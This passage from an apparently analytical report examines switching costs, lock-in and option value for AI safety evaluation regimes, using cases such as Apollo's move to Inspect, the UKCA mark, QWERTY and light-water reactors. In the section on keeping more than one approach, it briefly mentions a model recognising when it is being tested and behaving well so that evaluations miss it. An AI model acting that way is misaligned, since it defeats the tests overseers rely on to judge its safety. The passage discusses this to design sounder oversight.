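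Switching to Inspect would also give Apollo less control over the design. Apollo's own software prioritized type safety, which catches certain programming errors early, and Inspect did not. A general tool might be more complicated than one Apollo had built for its own needs, and new features might take longer to arrive. Moving the existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs. These were all future disadvantages, and Apollo did not list the year it had already spent on its own software as a reason to keep it.

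Apollo then spent three months building and running tests in Inspect. It met various problems but judged none fundamental. The trial also gave it evidence about its main concerns. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked. Apollo concluded that the developers would take its needs seriously and maintain the software for at least a few years.

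Apollo decided that moving to Inspect would "pay itself back" by letting it build better tests faster. Part of this gain did not depend on other evaluators using Inspect. Apollo expected the migration to take weeks, while building the same features itself would take months. The rest of the gain came from coordination. Apollo called Inspect the obvious "Schelling point" for evaluators, an option people settle on because each expects the others to, and thought the benefits would grow as more evaluators joined.

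Apollo was also in an easier position than the lone mover in the ten-evaluator example, because no one else used its old software and it had no sharing benefits to lose. Apollo estimated the benefit of moving before the full migration, so the estimate does not show that the move saved time in the end. But by publishing its reasons and urging others to consider Inspect, Apollo made the next evaluator's decision less uncertain.

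### Britain's UKCA mark

After Brexit, Britain tried to leave a shared standard on its own. The CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union rules on matters such as safety and environmental protection. The British government created a replacement, the UK Conformity Assessed (UKCA) mark, which became valid in January 2021. Existing EU product rules stayed in British law, so at first the two marks covered nearly the same requirements. The new mark's main attraction was that Britain could later set different rules.

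The government first planned to stop accepting the CE mark in January 2022. According to the National Law Review, it delayed the change three times, finally to the end of 2024. On 1 August 2023 it abandoned the deadline. The Department for Business and Trade said in *UK Government announces extension of CE mark recognition for businesses* that it would keep accepting the CE mark indefinitely under 18 sets of regulations, which cover products from toys to lifts.

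The law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in *UK government heralds 'indefinite' CE marking recognition in GB market* (2023) that businesses had already incurred significant costs to prepare, and that the bodies that test products had also changed how they worked. It thought they were unlikely to recover the money. In an official survey that April, 48% of manufacturers whose products needed one of the marks said they already used UKCA.

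That money was sunk, and the government did not count it when it assessed the change. The Department for Business and Trade's *Impact Assessment for the Product Safety and Metrology etc. (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) compares the future costs of making UKCA compulsory with those of accepting both marks. The table gives its central estimates for British manufacturers and other affected organisations over ten years, in 2023 prices.

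| Effect of accepting both marks | £m |
|---|---|
| Fees saved on second assessments | 584.0 |
| Staff time saved on those assessments | 33.6 |
| New markings and labels avoided | 31.0 |
| Time spent learning the amended rules | −8.1 |
| Net saving | 640.5 |

Most of the saving comes from about 2,000 manufacturers that sell in both Britain and the EU and had not adopted UKCA. The department assumed that each has six product ranges a year that need an outside assessment. For four in ten of these ranges, a British test body would repeat the whole assessment, at about £13,300 each. For the rest, it would review the European results and issue a new certificate, at about £2,000 each. The total is roughly £39,000 a year per firm. The department counted no such saving for firms that sell only in Britain, since they need one assessment under either system. The first two rows of the table are therefore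 an estimate of coordination value, meaning what British exporters gain when one assessment serves both markets.

In the ten-evaluator example, everyone else would have followed once four evaluators had moved. Nearly half of British manufacturers had adopted UKCA, but that did little to make it more useful to exporters, who would still need the CE mark to sell in the EU. Foreign suppliers also had little reason to follow Britain. Some told the government that they would limit what they sold there if it stopped accepting the CE mark. Britain was importing about £110bn a year of goods that needed one of the marks, around half of it from the EU.

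The estimate is uncertain, ranging from £185m to £1.66bn, and it omits some of the case for UKCA. The department did not try to value the safety or environmental benefits that different British rules might bring. It also had no figure for the losses of Britain's 145 approved test bodies, though it accepted that some might close and that their expertise might be difficult and slow to rebuild if Britain needed it again. Losing that expertise would be a future cost of accepting the CE mark, unlike the money the bodies had already spent preparing for UKCA. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such assessments, rated the cost-benefit analysis "weak" in *The Product Safety and Metrology etc. (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), mainly because it lacked an estimate of the test bodies' losses. The committee also suggested considering whether accepting the CE mark would make it harder or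 more expensive for Britain to set its own rules later.

The committee pointed out that the saving would be about zero compared with existing practice, because firms could already use either mark. For this decision, though, the department was right to compare the change with a future without CE recognition, because the law would have ended that recognition without new legislation.

Firms that adopted UKCA can keep using it. According to the government policy paper *Product safety and metrology regulatory changes*, firms have been able to use either the UKCA or the CE mark in 21 product areas since October 2024. They can also put the UKCA mark on a product that meets recognised EU rules, a route called "Fast-Track UKCA". But British test bodies can certify products only for UKCA, while firms can use a certificate from an EU body in both markets, according to the official guidance *Placing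 UKCA or CE marked products on the market in Great Britain* (2026). An exporter that wants one assessment therefore has good reason to choose a European body, which is likely to weaken the British ones further.

Britain can still diverge from EU product rules. Before the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, ministers lacked the power to end recognition of the EU's CE mark or extend it to updated EU rules, according to a document UK Parliament published with the bill. The Act lets them do either, product by product.

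The government left medical devices out of the 2023 decision, but it now plans to treat most of them the same way. In October 2026 the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, announced that Britain would accept qualifying CE-marked devices indefinitely. Law (2026), in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*, reports that this effectively shelves a plan to require a separate British mark by 2030. According to InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*, the change affects around 90% of devices. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that it still needs legislation and Parliament's approval.

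The MHRA had already proposed to focus the UKCA mark on innovative technologies that come to market first in Britain, including AI used as a medical device. A national mark makes more sense for a product that no other country has approved, because Britain has no foreign approval to rely on.

### A common format for safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. These laws may increase the value of a common format, with shared headings, definitions and units that let readers find and compare the same information in each company's document. The companies could still choose different safeguards.

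Companies can get some of the benefit without agreeing with one another. A developer covered by all three laws can save work by writing one framework that satisfies them all, much as an exporter saves by using one mark. Where the laws differ only in strictness, it can follow the strictest. California generally allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours should meet both deadlines. Following the strictest law doesn't work if two states define an incident differently or ask for different evidence.

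Comparing companies requires them to coordinate on a format. If one framework sets its thresholds by what a model can do alone and another by how much the model helps a novice, a regulator cannot easily tell which is stricter. Five frameworks in one format allow ten comparisons between pairs of companies, and a sixth adds five more. The laws oblige more companies to publish, which increases the number of useful comparisons. State officials will need to make these comparisons because the laws give them several frameworks to read.

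But publication alone may not produce a common format. Regulators, researchers and the public get most of the benefit of comparison, while the companies do the rewriting. A company with weak safeguards may even prefer a document that is hard to compare. Even without identical laws, a state could solve this by acting as the lead adopter. If California issued a template and the other two states accepted it, each company would have a reason to use it whatever its rivals did. The states could also accept frameworks written for one another's laws, as Britain does with products that meet EU rules.

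The states could test fairly cheaply whether a template is worth having. Analysts would answer the same ten questions about five companies, first from the companies' own documents and then from versions in a common format, and the states would compare the time taken and the number of mistakes. If the difference is small, the format has little coordination value. It would be best to run the test soon, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect only in January 2027 and companies have not yet built their routines around three separate sets of requirements. But early choices tend to disproportionately influence what later users adopt, so a hasty template could cause trouble for years.

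### Keeping more than one approach

Evaluators who share a method can also share its mistakes. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in ten. If ten evaluators all use it on the same dangerous model, they may all miss the danger, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should. A second test that also misses one in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the chance that both tests miss a dangerous model to one in a hundred.

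Two tests are rarely fully independent. Suppose each test misses 10% of problems, and half of each test's misses have a common cause, such as a model that recognises when someone is testing it and behaves well. The chance that both tests miss a problem is then about 5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. A second test is most useful if it works differently from the first. If the first test examines a model's answers, for example, examining its internal workings would add more than asking a new set of similar questions.

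Farrell and Klemperer mention a related argument, which they compare to preserving biodiversity. If everyone does well with one standard, people may be slower to adopt a better but incompatible one. A few users of other standards would keep those alternatives available and show how they perform.

Evaluators lose some of the benefits of sharing a tool when one of them uses a different one. In the ten-evaluator example, an evaluator that used a different tool of equal quality would lose 9, and each of the other nine would lose 1, for a total loss of 18. If it used both tools instead, it would bear a cost of 2 to adopt the second, plus the cost of running it, and no evaluator would lose the benefits of sharing. METR briefly used two tools in this way in its bridging study.

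Evaluators can also share some parts of their work and vary others. Users of Inspect, for example, can exchange code while asking different questions about a model. A fault in Inspect could still affect all of them, although someone is more likely to notice it when there are many users. Similarly, AI companies could report in the same format while using different methods to assess risk.

An evaluator that maintains a second method bears most of the cost, while everyone who relies on the results benefits from the extra check. Evaluators will therefore probably maintain too few second methods on their own. A government or foundation that wants the check may have to pay for it, and should choose a method whose likely errors differ from those of the shared method.

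## Lock-in and whether it shows that a regime is good

A regime is locked in when switching costs are high enough to keep it in place whether or not a better one exists. Skills, records and shared use can all cause lock-in. People sometimes infer that a test suite must be good because nearly every evaluator uses it and none of them leaves. Economists have debated since the 1980s how far a technology's survival shows that it is good, mostly by studying typewriters, video recorders and nuclear reactors.

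### How an early lead becomes permanent

Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) uses a model to show how a technology can come to dominate a market partly by luck. He had set out a first version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience and improve it. Each adopter picks whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, and then keeps it.

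Suppose A and B are testing tools, and the table shows what each is worth to a newly founded evaluator.

| Type of evaluator | Value of tool A | Value of tool B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + number already using A | 8 + number already using B |
| S | 4 + number already using A | 10 + number already using B |

At first, R evaluators choose A and S evaluators choose B. Once B is three users ahead, R evaluators choose B too, because B's lead outweighs their natural preference for A, which is worth 2. Once A is seven users ahead, S evaluators choose A. After either point, every newcomer picks the leading tool, so its lead keeps growing.

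Until then, each arrival moves the lead by one in either direction with equal probability. The chance of reaching one limit before the other depends on how far away each limit is. A needs a lead of seven and B needs a lead of three, so A wins three times in ten and B seven. The contest lasts 21 arrivals on average, but B wins after only three if the first three evaluators are all type S.

B is the better tool for the group. If everyone used B instead of A, each R evaluator would lose 2 and each S evaluator would gain 6. But the evaluators end up with the worse tool 30% of the time, even though each made the best choice available when they arrived.

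How much an evaluator loses by going against the majority doesn't show which tool won. Suppose A wins at the 21st arrival, with 14 users to B's 7, and another 50 evaluators then adopt it. The next S evaluator would get 68 from A and 17 from B, and so would lose 51 by choosing B. If B had won instead, by 12 users to 9, and then gained another 50, the next R evaluator would get 70 from B and 19 from A, and so would also lose 51 by choosing A.

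In this example the better tool usually wins the early contest, so winning it is some evidence of quality. The 50 later adoptions add no further evidence, because those evaluators would have chosen whichever tool was ahead. Someone judging a popular test suite should therefore ask why its first users chose it, and give little weight to how many adopted it after it became standard.

Arthur also found that small subsidies lose their effect after lock-in. In the example, a subsidy slightly above 2 for each new user of B would ensure that B wins if the subsidy started with the first arrival. Once A has its 50 followers, the subsidy would have to exceed 51 to attract even the evaluators who naturally prefer B.

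These results hold only if a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Hydroelectric power becomes less attractive, because builders use the best dam sites first, and technologies of that sort tend to share a market. Arthur thought the most common real cases of lock-in involve changing conditions more than luck. People adopt something for good reasons, as they did the programming language FORTRAN in the 1950s, and by the time their needs change they have built too much around it to switch easily. A set of tests that worked well for the models of 2023 could stay in use after it stops being useful for the same reason.

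### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop its metal typebars from jamming. Remington, an arms maker, acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873. Its mechanics then adjusted the layout, leaving all the letters of the brand name, "TYPE WRITER", in the top row, where a salesman could find them quickly.

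At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs had no typebars to jam. The ten letters in the main row of one competing keyboard, the "Ideal", can spell more than 70% of English words. The industry still settled on QWERTY in the 1890s. David's explanation begins with touch typing, which its inventors adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers already had, so each new user made QWERTY cheaper for the rest. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists found it hard to relearn a layout.

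David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardised on "the wrong system", QWERTY. He cited the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, whose users have held most of the world's speed-typing records. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the extra speed from this layout would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

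Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. *The Dvorak Keyboard* calls the Navy experiments biased at best. Earle Strong later ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration. *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that his typists needed 100 hours of training on Dvorak to regain their old speed. Strong then trained them further alongside an equally able group who stayed with QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters have accused this study of bias too.

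If Dvorak made people 5% faster after 100 hours of practice, they would have to type for 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to recover the practice time. A professional typist might then switch and an occasional one should not, but if Strong was right, neither should switch. Either way, most people would probably still use QWERTY because schools teach it and shops sell it, so its survival cannot settle the dispute.

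### When persistence is a mistake

Dvorak's layout could be better without anyone having made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the influence of early events on later outcomes. The table gives an invented AI example of each.

| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice still shapes the present but does no harm. | A company numbers its risk levels when letters would have worked equally well. |
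| Second | A choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. | A law covers only models that take a lot of computing power to train, and developers later find ways to make small models dangerous. |
| Third | People could have avoided the error, or could correct it now, at a cost below the benefit. | Ten evaluators know of a better tool and could easily agree to adopt it, but each waits for the others. |

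Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a complaint about lock-in is valid only if people can fix the error or could have fixed it. A critic must therefore show a feasible way to reach a better regime as well as describe one, and the cost of getting everyone to agree counts as much as any other cost. If ten evaluators would gain $1m in total from a new tool but would have to spend $2m negotiating to adopt it together, they are right to keep the tool they have.

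Their third degree includes errors that people could have avoided in the past but cannot profitably correct today. A reviewer deciding whether to replace a regime should separate the question of whether an error was avoidable from the question of whether it is worth correcting now. If the drafters of a law ignored good advice, the government has a reason to improve how it drafts laws, but replacing that law may still cost more than it is worth. A law whose drafters did everything right may also be well worth replacing now.

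Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree errors are hard to find in markets because anyone who notices one can profit from correcting it. In an example they take from Arthur, technology A is worth more to the first adopter, but B becomes better after enough people adopt it. B's owner could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments and A's owner only 1,450, so the better technology, B, would win.

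They also question a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of the VHS video recorder over Sony's Betamax, which the online explainer *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives as a case in which an inferior system won. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had almost the whole American market for nearly two years. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours and Betamax for two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, so Sony's early lead had not protected it from a product that customers preferred.

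Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that lock-in is generally rare because small groups of users can negotiate with one another and firms often have good reasons to make their products compatible with other firms'. He points out that the European Commission expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate its market, but the success of Adobe Flash and Apple's iTunes soon proved that prediction wrong.

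These arguments apply only partly to safety regimes. There are few leading AI developers and evaluators, so they may be able to negotiate as Spulber describes. But nobody owns a common reporting format, so nobody could pay companies to adopt it early and recover the money from later users. A poor safety regime could also last longer than a poor video recorder because its errors are harder to notice. Someone whose tape ran out before the end of a film knew at once that it was too short, but an evaluator may not learn for years that its tests miss a danger.

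### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used their history to illustrate Arthur's theory. He wrote that light water dominated the market although people considered it inferior to other technologies. He attributed this largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines.

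The naval programme gave light-water reactors a lead before there was a civilian market. The first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in Pennsylvania in 1957, used a reactor developed from the Navy's work. The US government subsidised early plants, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold several at fixed prices that turned out to be below cost. Each plant gave the firms that built and ran light-water reactors more experience. Other designs, such as those cooled by gas or moderated by heavy water, had fewer customers and less chance to improve.

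The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Like Cowan, it attributes the outcome to factors largely outside the technology. The Navy needed a reactor small enough to fit in a submarine, but small size is of little use to a power station. Farrell and Klemperer call this "excess early power", meaning that early adopters' preferences count for more than those of later ones.

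It is less certain that light-water reactors were a bad choice. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) describes the alternatives they displaced as safer and more economical. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. But nobody has run most of these alternatives on a large scale, so their supporters are comparing the known faults of one design with forecasts for another. Governments that backed other designs had mixed results. Britain ordered its first advanced gas-cooled power station, Dungeness B, in 1965, but it did not supply electricity until 1983. Canada's heavy-water reactors did better, and other countries bought them.

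Lock-in is partly responsible for this uncertainty, since an industry that builds only one design learns little about the others. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a later model of Cowan's in which each trial of a technology both improves it and shows how good it is. The buyer pays for the trial, but everyone learns from it, so buyers acting separately try too few alternatives. A government could correct this by paying for some trials itself. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore accept that the error in Cowan's model is remediable in principle, although a real government might choose the wrong designs to test.

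Safety rules can deepen lock-in. *Technology lock-in accidents* lists regulation, along with commercial and institutional causes, among the reasons a major technology is hard to displace. In the United States, for example, the NRC's general design criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled nuclear plants and serve only as guidance for other types. A limit on the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel makes sense in a light-water reactor, but many molten-salt reactors would have no such tubes because their fuel would be dissolved in a hot liquid. A company that wants to build one has to persuade the regulator that some rules do not apply and help it work out replacements. The first applicant bears most of the expense of this work, and later applicants benefit.

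An AI law could have the same effect. If it requires developers to test a finished model before release, a company whose system keeps learning after release has no obvious way to comply, even if its safeguards are better. Legislators could instead require a result, such as a low chance that the system helps someone build a weapon, and let companies choose how to achieve it. This leaves more room for new methods, but it is harder to check whether a company has achieved a result than whether it ran a specified test.

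### Switching costs created on purpose

Nobody planned the lock-in of QWERTY, but suppliers can create switching costs deliberately. Suppose a company monitors its AI systems with software that stores records in a private format, so moving to a rival product would cost $2m. The rival charges $1m a year, and the company expects to need monitoring for two more years. Switching would cost $4m over those two years, so the present supplier can charge just under $2m a year, almost twice its rival's price, without losing the customer.

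The customer may receive some of this money in advance, because suppliers that expect to profit from locked-in customers compete to win them with low introductory prices. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff". They show that this kind of competition can work as well as ordinary competition in simple models but usually does not in practice. Incompatibility is often more profitable for suppliers, especially dominant ones, even when it is inefficient. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, and they favour policies that encourage compatibility.

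An evaluator could lock in its clients by withholding raw results, so that nobody else can continue the series of tests, or by issuing certificates that depend on its own software. Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models on published test questions. A client can ask whether a narrower restriction would work as well. For example, an evaluator that needs to keep its questions secret could still release the scores, or show the questions to another evaluator in confidence.

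An established AI company that already follows an elaborate procedure may lobby for a law that requires everyone to follow it. The law would cost the company almost nothing and its rivals a great deal, so any later attempt to replace it would threaten the company's advantage. The procedure may still be a good one, but the company's support for it is poor evidence of that.

A deliberately created switching cost belongs in the decision rule if the organisation would have to bear it. But the organisation should first find out whether it can avoid the cost. A supplier can release records in an open format as soon as a contract or law requires it, whereas typists need time to relearn a keyboard.

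### How lock-in weakens the discipline on AI vendors

Customers who cannot easily leave may also have less influence over safety. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses it. A regulator punishes the vendor if the system causes harm and there is evidence to act on. The regulator's powers are fixed in advance, and the other two make their choices in order:

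1. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit, t, and how much effort to put into preventing harm, e.
2. The deployer adopts the system if t reaches a minimum that its purchasing rules set. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m.
3. Harm occurs with probability θ − e, where θ is the risk without any preventive effort. Evidence for the regulator emerges with probability 1 − exp(−αt − βm), so it becomes more likely with easier auditing or closer monitoring. The constants α and β set how much each contributes.

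The deployer pays for monitoring because evidence of harm can help it recover some of its losses. It can recover a share δ of those losses if leaving is free, but only δ/(1 + s) if the switching cost is s, so a locked-in deployer monitors less. The regulator then gets less evidence, so the vendor faces a smaller expected penalty and spends less on preventing harm.

The vendor also has no reason to make its system easier to audit than the purchasing rules require, since more openness costs money and exposes the vendor to more penalties. It meets the visible requirement exactly but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society, which Burnat and Davidson call "proxy compliance". Because the requirement doesn't change when switching costs rise, the vendor's paperwork can look the same while the system becomes less safe.

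The table shows their worked example, in which harm is 60% likely if the vendor does nothing. "Independent audit" is the extra exposure to penalties from audits that neither the vendor nor the deployer controls.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Preventive effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
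| Easier switching and audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Reducing the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers the chance of harm by about a quarter. Making switching free would lower it only to 21%, according to the same equations. In the last row, the audits account for the entire result. An audit exposure of about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate harm in this example at any level of lock-in. Easier switching is therefore useful mainly where independent audits are weak or absent. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become a formality if the auditor lacks independence, access or the right to publish.

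The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real market, and the results depend heavily on some assumptions. Burnat and Davidson assume that switching costs reduce what a deployer can recover, which is plausible when its main leverage is the threat to leave. But a hospital that can sue for damages may recover as much whether or not it is locked in. They also assume that there is only one vendor, and that the deployer decides whether to adopt the system based on how easy it is to audit, not how safe it is. With several vendors, a careful buyer might choose the safest before becoming locked in.

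Burnat and Davidson's main prediction is that deployers more tied to a vendor will monitor less and suffer more harm. Researchers could test this by comparing deployers that have built a great deal around one vendor's system with those that could switch easily. Burnat and Davidson suggest measuring lock-in by the cost of retraining and by how many of a deployer's tools work with only one vendor. The comparison would need to account for how risky each deployer's uses are, because organisations with riskier uses may also build more around a single system.

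### Counting lock-in before and after adoption

An organisation should count lock-in both when it considers adopting a regime and when it considers leaving one. The cost of getting out later is a reason not to adopt a regime, but once the regime is in place, that cost is part of the switching cost, K, and favours staying.

Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two new suites for the next three years. Suite X would yield $12m and suite Y $11m. X keeps its results in a private format, so leaving it after three years would cost $5m, compared with $1m for Y. If there is a 50% chance that the evaluator will have to leave then, the expected cost of leaving is $2.5m for X and $0.5m for Y. That makes X worth $9.5m and Y worth $10.5m, so the evaluator should choose Y. X is better only if the chance of having to leave is below 25%, which seems optimistic given how often METR has had to revise its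 suite.

If the evaluator chose X anyway, the $5m would become a reason to keep it. Three years later, the evaluator should reject a replacement that would bring an extra $4m, even if choosing X had been a mistake, but accept one that would bring an extra $6m.

Before adopting X, the evaluator could also try to make leaving cheaper. If $300,000 of programming would let the evaluator export its results to other suites and cut the cost of leaving from $5m to $1m, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of leaving was above 7.5%. The same programming might be much harder after three years, when the evaluator has thousands of results to convert and the people who designed the format have left.

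A government should count the lock-in its rules create for everyone. If a state requires ten companies to use a reporting template that each would later have to spend $5m to replace, the possible future cost is $50m, though the state might pay almost none of it.

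## When to switch under uncertainty

An organisation that is unsure whether a new safety regime would be better can often put off the decision and run a trial first. The gain from keeping the choice open until more is known is called option value, and it can justify delay even when switching now looks worthwhile on average. But delay can also do serious harm, especially if the present regime might fail to prevent a disaster in the meantime.

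### A pilot before switching

Suppose switching to a new suite would cost an evaluator $4m and could not be reversed. Over the next four years, the new suite is equally likely to prove $3m a year better than the old one or $1m a year worse. On average it is better by $1m a year, or $4m in total, which equals the switching cost, so the expected net gain from switching now is zero.

The evaluator could instead spend $0.5m on a one-year pilot and switch only if the pilot succeeds. The table compares the two plans with keeping the old suite, in millions of dollars.

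| Plan | If the new suite is better | If it is worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Pilot first | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The pilot costs $0.5m, and if the new suite is better, the evaluator also loses a year of its benefits. But if the new suite is worse, the pilot keeps the evaluator from making an $8m mistake. The pilot would be worth running at any price up to $2.5m.

This assumes that the pilot always gives the right answer. If it were right four times in five, it would be worth $0.8m, and if it were right two times in three, it would be worth nothing.

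The result also depends on the switch being irreversible. If the evaluator could return to the old suite free of charge after a bad first year, switching now would be worth $1.5m. If it could also recover more than $1m of the switching cost, it should skip the pilot.

### Uncertainty and the range of inertia

In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit worked out when a firm should enter or leave a market if the price of its product moves unpredictably. Suppose a product costs $1 a unit to make, entering the market costs $4 for each unit of yearly output, and the interest rate is 2.5%. If the price were sure not to change, the firm should enter at any price above $1.10, which covers production and interest on the entry cost. Once in the market, it should leave only if the price is below $1. If the price varies by about 10% a year, then by Dixit's equations the firm should wait to enter until the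 price rises to $1.47, and once in, stay until it falls to $0.77.

Uncertainty therefore widens the range of prices at which an existing firm should stay but an outsider should not enter, from 10 cents to 70 cents. The outsider waits because the price may soon fall, while the existing firm tolerates losses because the price may recover and it would then have to pay to re-enter. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) offers this as an explanation of why real firms are slow to invest and then stay through long periods of losses.

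The range of inertia for a safety regime widens in the same way if three conditions hold:

- Changing regimes costs money that the organisation cannot recover.
- The organisation can wait and still switch later.
- The advantage of one regime over the other keeps changing unpredictably, and the organisation can observe it while it waits.

The last condition often doesn't hold for evaluators. A firm can see the market price without entering the market, but an evaluator may learn little about a new suite until someone tries it. In that case, waiting without running a pilot only delays the decision.

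Dixit's result about leaving can also reverse for research. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, found that a firm with a research project whose outcome is unpredictable tends to abandon the research quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while the project still has a positive expected profit. A team still trying to invent a test therefore cannot assume that uncertainty is a reason to persist.

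### Why no simple score ranks the options

An organisation with several possible regimes might hope to score each one and choose the highest. Mathematicians study such choices as "bandit problems", named after slot machines, in which a player learns how good an option is only by using it. Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that such a score exists if switching is free. An option's score is roughly the smallest guaranteed payment for which the player would give it up permanently, so it depends only on that option and the discount rate. The proof requires that using one option reveals nothing about the others, that unused options do not change, that the discount rate is constant and that the choices never end.

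*Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) shows that no such score always gives the right answer when switching is costly, even if every switch costs the same and the score accounts for which option is in use.

The difficulty is the cost of coming back. Suppose an evaluator has two possible replacements for its old suite, again over four years:

- Suite B costs $12m to adopt and is certain to be better than the old suite by $3.25m a year, so it is worth $1m.
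- Suite C is the uncertain suite from the pilot example. It costs $4m, and in this case the evaluator can find out how good it is only by adopting it for a year.

If the evaluator can return to the old suite at no cost, C is worth $1.5m and is better than B. If returning costs $2m, C is worth only $0.5m and B is better. The ranking of B and C therefore depends on the cost of returning to the old suite, which no separate score for B or C could include.

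An evaluator therefore has to compare whole plans, including what it would do if the new regime turned out worse than expected. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* describes a later shortcut that gives each option one score for continuing with it and another for switching to it, but the two scores only partly identify the best policy.

Banks and Sundaram mention an exception that Martin Weitzman found in 1979. Simple scores work in a closely related problem where a person pays to try an option the first time but can return to it for free. An evaluator can bring its own choice closer to this case by keeping the old suite working after it switches.

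### When waiting is wrong

Damage can be as irreversible as spending, and then delay does lasting harm. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a government that can spend $2bn to stop a pollutant that accumulates in the environment. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, it will do either $10 or $30 a year, with equal probability. The government can act now, or wait ten years and act only if the damage has risen to $30.

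A standard cost-benefit analysis favours acting now over never acting by $0.5bn, but waiting is worth $87m more than acting now. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how this result changes with Pindyck's assumptions.

| Case | Expected spending saved by waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,330 | 1,243 | Wait |
| The pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2% | 1,330 | 1,492 | Act now |
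| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1,330 | 824 | Wait |
| The government can recover 90% of its spending by reversing the policy | 726 | 824 | Act now |

The case for acting early is stronger when the damage lasts longer or when the government can reverse the policy. The economist Sims notes that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage in models of this kind.

In Pindyck's example, greater uncertainty favours waiting, even though it makes the worst case worse, because the government can still act in ten years if the news is bad. This reasoning fails if the disaster could happen during those ten years.

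The pilot example changes in the same way if the old suite might miss a catastrophe. Suppose such a failure would cost $100m, and the new suite would prevent it even if it proved no better in other ways. A 1% yearly chance of failure then means an expected loss of $1m a year. The table shows each plan's value relative to keeping the old suite, in millions of dollars.

| Yearly chance of failure under the old suite | Switch now | Pilot first |
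|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.8% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2% | 8 | 5 |

Above 0.8% a year, the evaluator should switch without a pilot. For the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier break-even calculation, the threshold would be about 1 in 12.5 million a year.

These thresholds assume that the new suite is sure to remove the risk. If it removed the risk only when it also proved better in other ways, the threshold for the $100m failure would rise from 0.8% to 4%. People who want to skip a pilot because the old regime is dangerous therefore need evidence of the danger and evidence that the new suite would be safer.

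Temporary protection against failure can make a pilot worthwhile again. Suppose the yearly chance of failure is 1%, and a company could eliminate that risk during the pilot year by postponing its riskiest release, which would cost $0.2m. The pilot would then be worth $4.3m, compared with $4m for switching now.

Waiting can also be a mistake because switching becomes more expensive as more people use the old regime. In the original pilot example, without the risk of catastrophe, the pilot loses its whole $2m advantage if the switching cost doubles to $8m during the year. A reporting rule could easily become more expensive to replace this way, because each additional company that builds its routines around it would have to change them later.

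### How fast AI progress affects the choice

Fast AI progress gives a new regime less time to make up for its switching cost, which favours keeping the old one, but it also makes the old regime obsolete sooner.

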